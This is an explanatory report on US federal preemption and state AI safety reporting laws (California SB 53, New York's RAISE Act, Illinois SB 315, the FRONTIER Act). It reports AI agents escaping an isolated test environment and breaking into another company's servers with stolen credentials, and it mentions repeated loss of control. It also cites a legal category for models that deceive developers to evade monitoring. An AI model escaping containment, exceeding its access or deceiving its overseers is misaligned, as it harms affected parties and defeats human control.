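# Federal reporting floors and state authority over AI safety laws

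## What is a federal reporting floor?

A federal reporting floor is a national minimum of safety information that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must disclose, and that states may exceed. The term comes from American federalism, in which Congress and the states can regulate the same company at the same time. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety documents and report dangerous incidents, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in 2026. Congress had enacted no counterpart by late November 2026, although a bipartisan House bill was pending. A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in force. The usual alternative is a ceiling, which states may not exceed.

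These laws apply to few companies. A frontier developer is usually defined as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which also exceed a revenue threshold, usually $500 million a year. The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property damage caused by a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsors the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

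### What developers disclose, and to whom

AI safety laws can require up to four things. The most general is a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum in June 2026, compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, an earlier federal discussion draft by the same two sponsors. The draft would require a framework to cover the threshold at which the company considers a risk catastrophic, its measures against that risk, its internal governance, and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). The company would have to review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The Forum found that these requirements closely resemble those in the state laws.

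A developer publishes a transparency report, also called a model card, for a single model before or at its release. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's risk assessments, and any part outsiders played in those assessments.

A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the government, such as the theft of a model's weights. Each law defines the term itself. Under the June draft, the developer would notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California sets the same deadlines. New York's law and the Illinois bill allow 72 hours.

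The Illinois bill requires an outside audit, in which an independent examiner checks what the company reports. According to a July 2026 summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit every year and publish a redacted version of the result. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would have access to unredacted records at any time and judge whether the developers' precautions were adequate.

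The public, the government and the auditor each see different information, so a state that loses its own reporting law may also lose direct access to the information. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports and enforce the duties. A state could then learn of incidents without having its own incident-reporting law.

None of the four duties by itself stops a company from releasing a model. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described the state frontier bills then pending as largely transparency and whistleblower measures, though New York's version at the time would also have barred releases that posed unreasonable risks.

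### How federal law displaces state law

American states hold the police power, a general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. The federal government instead acts under powers that the Constitution lists, and the most important of these for AI is the power to regulate interstate commerce. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the federal law prevail. This is called preemption. As Rubenstein explains in *Federalism & Algorithms*, federal law can preempt state law, but the absence of federal law cannot.

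*Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes three types of preemption. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left no room for state law; nuclear safety is an example. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

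In every preemption case, courts look for what Congress intended, so much depends on how the statute is drafted. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

A common clause in federal statutes bars state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that such a clause barred California's rules for slaughterhouses because they went beyond the federal rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both. But the Court has read two statutes with this wording to let states keep requirements that match the federal ones and attach their own remedies, such as damages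 for injured people.

A savings clause, by contrast, lists the state laws that a federal law leaves in force. Under some savings clauses, a state law that gives consumers greater protection is not inconsistent with the federal statute, which is close to the definition of a floor. But a savings clause can protect less than its drafters hoped. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on a savings clause to hold that a car-safety statute did not expressly preempt a lawsuit over a car's design. It then held that the statute impliedly preempted the same lawsuit because the lawsuit conflicted with federal objectives. If Congress wanted a reporting floor, it would be wise to state plainly that stricter state deadlines do not frustrate its purposes.

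### Five ways to treat state law

Suppose federal law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to a federal office within 15 days. State A also requires a report to its own agency within 72 hours, while State B requires no report. A developer that does business in both states discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights. The table shows which reports the developer must file under each of five designs.

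| Design | What a state may still do | Owed in state A | Owed in state B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Keep or pass stricter rules | Federal report in 15 days and state report in 72 hours | Federal report in 15 days |
| Ceiling | At most, enforce a rule identical to the federal one | Federal report in 15 days | Federal report in 15 days |
| One-to-one preemption | Regulate whatever the federal law does not | Federal report in 15 days | Federal report in 15 days |
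| Substituted compliance (federal office accepts state A's report) | Set its own rule, which then counts federally if it qualifies | One report in 72 hours, good for both governments | Federal report in 15 days |
| Ban on state law with no federal replacement | Apply general laws that do not single out AI, if the ban spares them | Nothing | Nothing |

The floor makes the most difference in state B, where the developer previously had no duty to report. State B's legislature does not need to act, because the federal duty binds the company directly. In state A, the floor adds a federal filing to the one the state already required, although the developer might satisfy both laws by sending one document to both offices within 72 hours if the laws define an incident the same way.

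Federal and state reporting rules will often differ in ways that make neither clearly stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June 2026 draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws by not requiring actual harm, but more narrowly by leaving out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. Under a simple floor, this is inconvenient for the company but legally clear, because both duties apply. The law becomes harder to apply if the statute also displaces state laws that are weaker than the federal one. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act calling for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand and weaker ones would give way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who decides which laws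 are more protective. A flat 72-hour deadline, for example, is stricter than a 15-day deadline for ordinary incidents but weaker than a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

The legal scholar William Buzbee argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors and ceilings are different kinds of power. In his view, a ceiling is a "unitary federal choice" that removes every other regulator from the subject, so no state can correct the federal rule if it is wrong or goes out of date. Advocates of free markets defend ceilings for this exclusivity, since it gives a manufacturer one settled rule to plan around. Buzbee (2009) noted that floors were much more common than ceilings in older federal regulation.

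One-to-one preemption displaces state law only on the matters that the federal law regulates. The phrase comes from *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025), which proposes that the scope of preemption should correspond to the scope of federal policy, perhaps "close to 1:1". For example, a federal law on whistleblowers and model transparency would displace state laws on those two subjects but not on others.

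In the table, one-to-one preemption gives the same result as a ceiling because the only state duty in the example is one that federal law also regulates. The results would differ if state A also required a yearly outside audit and federal law did not address audits. One-to-one preemption would leave the audit rule in force, but a ceiling that covered all AI safety reporting would remove it, and neither state A nor federal law would then require the developer to be audited.

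Substituted compliance means that meeting one government's rule counts as meeting another's. The effective deadline depends on which government accepts the other's report. In the table, the federal office accepts state A's faster report, so the 72-hour deadline still applies and the company files only once. If state A instead accepted the federal report, the 15-day deadline would apply there, much as under a ceiling, except that state A would have chosen this arrangement and could reverse it.

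The last row differs from the others because it has no 15-day federal rule. Nash's *Null Preemption* (2010) gave its name to this arrangement, in which the federal government imposes no regulation of its own and also stops the states from filling the gap. Nash considered it justified only in rare cases, such as when national regulation would cost more than it was worth and state regulation would impose substantial costs on other states.

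In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models or systems (quoted in Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes such a moratorium, which pauses state authority, from preemption, which replaces it with federal law. The distinction would have made little difference during those ten years to a developer deciding whether to file a report.

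It is uncertain whether Congress can do this. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Congress evidently still has some room to block state rules while loosening federal ones, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did for airline rates, routes and services. Bullock regards that act as a legitimate precedent, though much narrower than the AI moratorium.

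Congress might also write the 15-day rule without mentioning state law. State A's 72-hour deadline would probably survive, much as it would under a floor, because a company can obey both laws by filing within 72 hours. But the company might still sue, arguing that Congress chose 15 days to allow time for a proper investigation and that a 72-hour deadline obstructs that purpose.

### Which risks, and which state laws

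A reporting bill involves two choices that people often confuse: which risks developers must report nationally (the scope of the duty) and which state laws the bill displaces (the scope of preemption). Congress can set each independently. For example, a federal law that covers only catastrophic risk could still displace state A's 72-hour rule, or even every state law on AI, while one that also requires reports of fraud, discrimination and harm to children could leave all of state A's rules in place.

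The 2025 moratorium was the extreme case, since it would have displaced almost all state AI laws without imposing any national duty. The June 2026 draft combined fairly narrow reporting duties, for frontier models and catastrophic risk, with a three-year bar on any state law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that this bar could cast doubt on laws about other subjects. For example, a state chatbot rule might require a company to change how it trains or tests its model before release, and a court could regard that as regulating development.

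The July text of the FRONTIER Act came closer to matching the state obligations it barred with federal ones. It barred new state obligations on AI developers in three areas that the bill itself regulates: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. But the bill's audit duty applied only to developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. The preemption clause, as the sponsor's office summarized it, had no such limit. The bill might therefore have displaced a state law requiring audits of a smaller frontier developer without requiring a federal audit in its place.

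*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, at which two speakers combined these choices in different ways. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections the states had devised and to leave direct clashes between federal and state requirements to ordinary conflict preemption. Both opposed wholesale preemption of state law, but they differed on how much the national law should cover.

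## What must AI developers already report under state law?

Three states have enacted reporting laws for frontier developers, but only California's is in force as of early December 2026. That law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

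The laws share much of their wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat, with small changes, the definition of a frontier developer in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. All three use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, counting later fine-tuning toward the first and affiliates' revenue toward the second. They cover a company from the start of training. The table shows the main differences.

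| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
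| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to write further rules | Only to recognize equivalent federal rules | Broad | None stated |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

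Like California, New York and Illinois give developers 24 hours to warn of an emergency. The warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that collects ordinary reports.

### What developers must publish or file

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include thresholds, precautions and security measures, which the June 2026 federal draft also lists, as well as the use of outside evaluators and the risks of the company's internal use of its own models. The statutes set no minimum standard for any topic. The company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, but it violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

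Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, but a smaller developer's report can contain little more than basic product information. Only large developers must summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

Some information goes only to the government. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries matter because a model can do damage before its release, and the transparency report is due only at release. In California, the developer can choose a different schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the state office must agree to the change.

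New York and Illinois, unlike California, bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its ownership and contact details and pays its share of the cost of running the program. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a permit, but neither law lets officials reject a complete filing because they think a model is dangerous.

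The main penalty clause in all three statutes applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

### What counts as an incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
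- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer therefore does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. The hypothetical state A in the earlier table had a broader rule than any real state. All three states use the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, and the losses must come from a single incident.

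An attack in July 2026 showed how much this definition leaves out. During testing, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped an environment the company had meant to isolate and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The reported damage was to computer systems, not people. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described SB 53's threshold as high, covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. That description is slightly too narrow, because the deception category requires no harm. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under that category, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

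### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied with its publication duties and its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

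An audit of this kind tests whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company whose framework promises little can pass by doing little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, adds that companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The statute requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and have demonstrated competence, but it gives no state agency explicit power to define those terms. Bullock considers the provision well drafted and blames the state's limited capacity to run a technical program for companies based elsewhere.

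On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create standards and a registry for AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Illinois will require audits, but it will not have a licensing system for auditors like the one California has begun to create.

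### When a federal report can replace a state report

Each of the three laws anticipates federal legislation and contains a form of substituted compliance. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to comply with the federal rule, meeting the federal requirement counts as meeting California's, and breaching the federal requirement violates California law. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

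This covers incident reporting only. The developer would still owe California its framework, its transparency reports and its summaries of internal risk.

If Congress passed a reporting floor with the deadlines in the June 2026 draft, which match California's, the state office would still have to compare the definitions of an incident, because the draft's is broader than SB 53's in one respect and narrower in another. If the office judged the two equivalent, a company could report only to the federal government. This would reduce the company's paperwork, but California could learn of fewer incidents directly than it does now, unless federal law gave states access to the reports.

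New York's clause is nearly the same, but it avoids this problem by requiring a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. But a federal deadline of 15 days could hardly count as equivalent to 72 hours, so under this floor the developer would probably continue to file separately in New York.

The Illinois clause covers more than those in California and New York, but its conditions are stricter. A developer can satisfy the whole Illinois act, including the framework and audit requirements, by complying with a designated federal law. That law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress passed an incident-reporting rule identical to the one in Illinois but left out audits, developers could not use the clause even for incident reports. Illinois must designate any federal law that meets its conditions,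 whereas the California and New York offices may choose whether to do so.

California and New York also accept federal guidance, which is ordinarily not binding. A developer that opts in violates state law if it then falls short, so a state attorney general could enforce otherwise voluntary federal guidance. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), went much further as introduced in February by Senator Bill Cunningham. It would have shielded developers from liability for some critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to European Union safety requirements, or entering a suitable agreement with a federal agency, would have counted as meeting those conditions.

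These clauses would have no effect if a federal ceiling displaced the state duties altogether.

States also decide how far their own cities may regulate AI developers. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further and reserves regulation of frontier models exclusively to the state, which removes the authority its larger cities would otherwise have under home rule. New York's act has no such clause, so the state's general law on local powers would govern any conflict with a local law.

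### The first year of SB 53

California began enforcing developers' duties before its official system for receiving reports was ready. In February 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released the system and was giving developers interim contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

Developers can comply with the publication duties while disclosing very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose "barebones" framework describes its precautions in cursory, general terms. Competitors typically published more, but Bullock sees no realistic way to use SB 53 to make xAI match them. This is one lawyer's assessment of one company, but it fits the statute, which requires a developer to address ten topics but sets no standard for how well. The enforcement clause may even encourage vagueness, since a developer is more likely to violate a specific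 commitment than a vague one.

New York may be able to demand more. Its law requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", and its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could use this power over California software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could.

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary, which will be anonymized and aggregated, is not due until 2027.

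On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relying on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair competition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes claims about dangerous testing and deceptive assurances of safety, and does not mention SB 53. The state seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaches of its reporting and framework duties, and it contains no general duty to test models safely. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI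 laboratory has identified.

According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also alleged that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Other states also had to ask for information. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

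The attack has led California to reconsider its law. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend the reporting duty to a range of loss-of-control incidents. In November, the resulting expert panel recommended reporting more kinds of incident, cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, requiring independent audits, and giving state officials the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

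### Do the three laws form a patchwork?

Opponents of state regulation often warn of a patchwork, meaning state laws so different that a company cannot follow them all with a single compliance program. Law firms writing about the Illinois statute in July 2026 disagreed about whether it adds to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, and Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called them essentially a national framework. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described the statute as adding to an emerging patchwork.

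Part of the disagreement is about which laws to count. Levi and colleagues meant state AI laws in general, which cover far more than frontier models. The rest is about emphasis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) stressed the 72-hour deadline and concluded that New York had set another unique standard. Both descriptions are close to the text of the laws, although "identical" leaves out the detail New York requires.

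The texts of the state laws support the harmonized reading for frontier reporting. The companies covered, the catastrophic risks, the ten framework topics and the four kinds of incident are almost the same in each state, and no state forbids anything that another requires. A developer could satisfy all three laws as written by preparing one detailed framework, reporting every incident to all three states within 72 hours, hiring an auditor that meets the Illinois standard, and keeping its ownership filings current in New York and Illinois.

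Having three laws still burdens developers. The reporting deadline runs from a different point in each state. In California it runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident, a word the statute does not define. In Illinois it runs from when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York uses both that test and a formal determination. A company could also face three separate penalties for missing one report, and three attorneys general could read the same definition in different ways. Duplication and uncertainty are easier to manage than contradictory commands. There is little direct evidence on whether these burdens are large for companies with revenues above $500 million.

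The similarity was also a political choice, and the states can reverse it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to California's law. Illinois then followed both states, and Capitol News Illinois described Illinois's law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. But if California adopted the 48-hour deadline, it would go from the longest of the three deadlines to the shortest, and New York's office could add requirements without waiting for the legislature.

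### States that tried and stopped, or are still trying

Most of the stricter proposals have failed so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington research institute's comparison covering the period through June 2026, found that states had enacted the more modest bills, which mirrored what leading companies already did, while the most demanding bills made no progress. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a shutdown capability. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the texts were final. CSIS also concluded that the shutdown requirement had lost support, but the California panel's November report has since made that conclusion out of date.

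Two bills with the same general structure were pending when CSIS wrote. Michigan's HB 4668 would require third-party audits, as Illinois does, but was not close to final approval. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would leave outside evaluation optional and require developers to disclose whether they used it.

Other states have addressed narrower parts of the subject. Virginia considered licensing independent auditors but enacted SB 384, which only orders a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers to tell the state whether a mass layoff is related to their use of AI. This duty applies to companies as employers, not as AI developers, and does not concern catastrophic risk.

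Utah's HB 286 failed for a different reason. Its sponsor, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, later argued in Washington for leaving catastrophic risks to the federal government. The bill used California's computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline. It also required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then failed in the Senate. Its reporting duties were no heavier than those California had already enacted,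 so the pattern CSIS found does not fully explain the result. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. As a senator-elect, he could bring the bill back in 2027.

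## What would the bills in Congress do to state reporting laws?

Congress had not displaced any state AI reporting law by December 4, 2026, but the proposals before it had changed a great deal in eighteen months, mostly in the states' favor. In 2025 the House passed language that would have suspended almost every AI-specific state law for ten years. By December 2026, none of the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress would preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each proposal's effect on state laws depends on a few words, and lawyers disagree about what some of them mean.

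### A ban with nothing in its place

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to pass the ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected on July 1, 2025. According to Bullock, it would have spared only generally applicable laws, such as ordinary fraud or negligence law. Reporting laws for frontier developers apply specifically to AI, so the moratorium would have blocked the later California, New York and Illinois laws.

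The constitutional doubt about the moratorium comes from *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures, whether to pass a law or not to pass one. A federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors.

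A clause can meet this test even when its wording addresses the states, as the Airline Deregulation Act's does. The Court in *Murphy* treated that act as ordinary preemption because it in effect gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. Supporters of an AI moratorium could likewise describe it as a federal right to build and sell AI free of AI-specific state laws. Opponents could reply that the moratorium sets no federal rules for AI companies, so it is an instruction to state legislatures. *Murphy* does not settle which description fits a moratorium that stands alone. The opponents' objection is much weaker against the 2026 bills, because they impose duties on developers as well as displacing state law.

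### What the White House asked for

President Trump responded to the Senate vote with an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the White House released a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to keep states out of "areas better suited to the Federal Government". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those protecting children and consumers, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

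This was a negotiating position, and a court could not have applied it as written. A developer might comply with SB 53 by publishing a few documents a year, a small burden for a company with revenues above $500 million. But a month earlier, the White House had called Utah's similar bill unfixable, so the administration evidently thought even reporting duties like these could be too much.

Republicans in Congress were also looking for legislation they could combine with preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee combined it with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described a plan by House Republican leaders and the administration to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, after two failed attempts to attach it to unrelated legislation.

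### "Specifically regulating the development"

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption with federal duties for frontier developers, and it would have displaced a narrower group of state laws. Section 121 would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bar would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

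The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it met the safety thresholds for release. A savings clause preserved state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on products and services built from it.

Courts would have had no direct precedent for the phrase "specifically regulating", which Bullock could not find in any existing preemption statute. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly regulates", two phrases that are already familiar. A statute that preempts state laws "relating to" a subject covers any law with a connection to it. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, preempts only state laws that "expressly regulate" the subject, so a judge need only look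 at what the state law names. Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test to the June wording, so that a state law would be preempted if its effect was to regulate development, whatever the law called itself.

He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses. California had regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs that could not walk and had banned the sale of their meat. The state argued that the ban regulated sales, which the federal clause on slaughterhouse operations did not cover. The Court rejected that defense because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If California had won, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked. A state that banned the release of models trained in a way it disliked would meet the same objection.

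Bullock concluded that the June draft would reach well beyond the three frontier reporting laws. He thought it would almost certainly preempt:

- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, on automated decisions about people;
- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things prohibits developing an AI system in order to produce child sexual abuse material;
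- some of California's privacy regulations.

Bullock shared the worry that chatbot laws such as Idaho's might be preempted too, if a company could comply only by retraining its model. He would have accepted losing the frontier laws in exchange for a strong federal program. He objected to losing the others, especially those that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as the risks grew.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replied in Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the clause was extremely narrow. He pointed out that Bullock repeatedly wrote of regulating "AI development" where the draft had "artificial intelligence model" development. The draft defined a model as a set of learned parameters and treated AI systems separately. Chilson estimated that companies produce dozens of significant new frontier models a year, while companies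 and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI systems or more. Many state laws call someone who builds a system a "developer", but the June draft would usually have classed building a system as deployment.

Chilson then went through Bullock's examples. He said that most of the companies Colorado regulates do not train models, and that Texas's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. He added that an Idaho chatbot operator can comply by using filters, account settings, disclosures and human review, without retraining anything, and that the Idaho law does not hold a model's developer liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. Chilson accepted that the clause would reach a few frontier safety laws and arguably parts of AB 2013 and one California privacy regulation.

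Chilson's argument is stronger for most laws already in force. Bullock quoted the full definition of development, but his summaries of it were broader than the text, and his Colorado and Texas examples depend on that breadth. The word "model" does not resolve the hardest case, however. Suppose a state bans offering any chatbot that can be persuaded to encourage self-harm, and filters cannot meet this standard. The savings clause expressly covers laws on offering AI products, which favors the state. But if every condition on release counted as a rule about deployment, a state could control training through those conditions, and the bar on regulating development would have little effect. The Supreme Court refused to read the meat statute that way.

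The savings clause also made it less certain that the draft would preempt the three frontier laws, though nearly everyone agreed that it would. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those laws and would also preempt AB 2013 and parts of SB 942, California's law on watermarking AI content. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper likewise expected that the draft could reach the frontier laws while sparing those on companion bots and commercial chatbots. But California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and some of the incidents a developer must report will happen after release. California could have argued that these duties survive because they concern deployment.

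State officials did not want to depend on such arguments. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the clause and predicting that the industry would "weaponize" it in court. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

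### "New substantive obligations"

Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into separate bills and put the frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the release from Obernolte's office announcing the bill, one supporter promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

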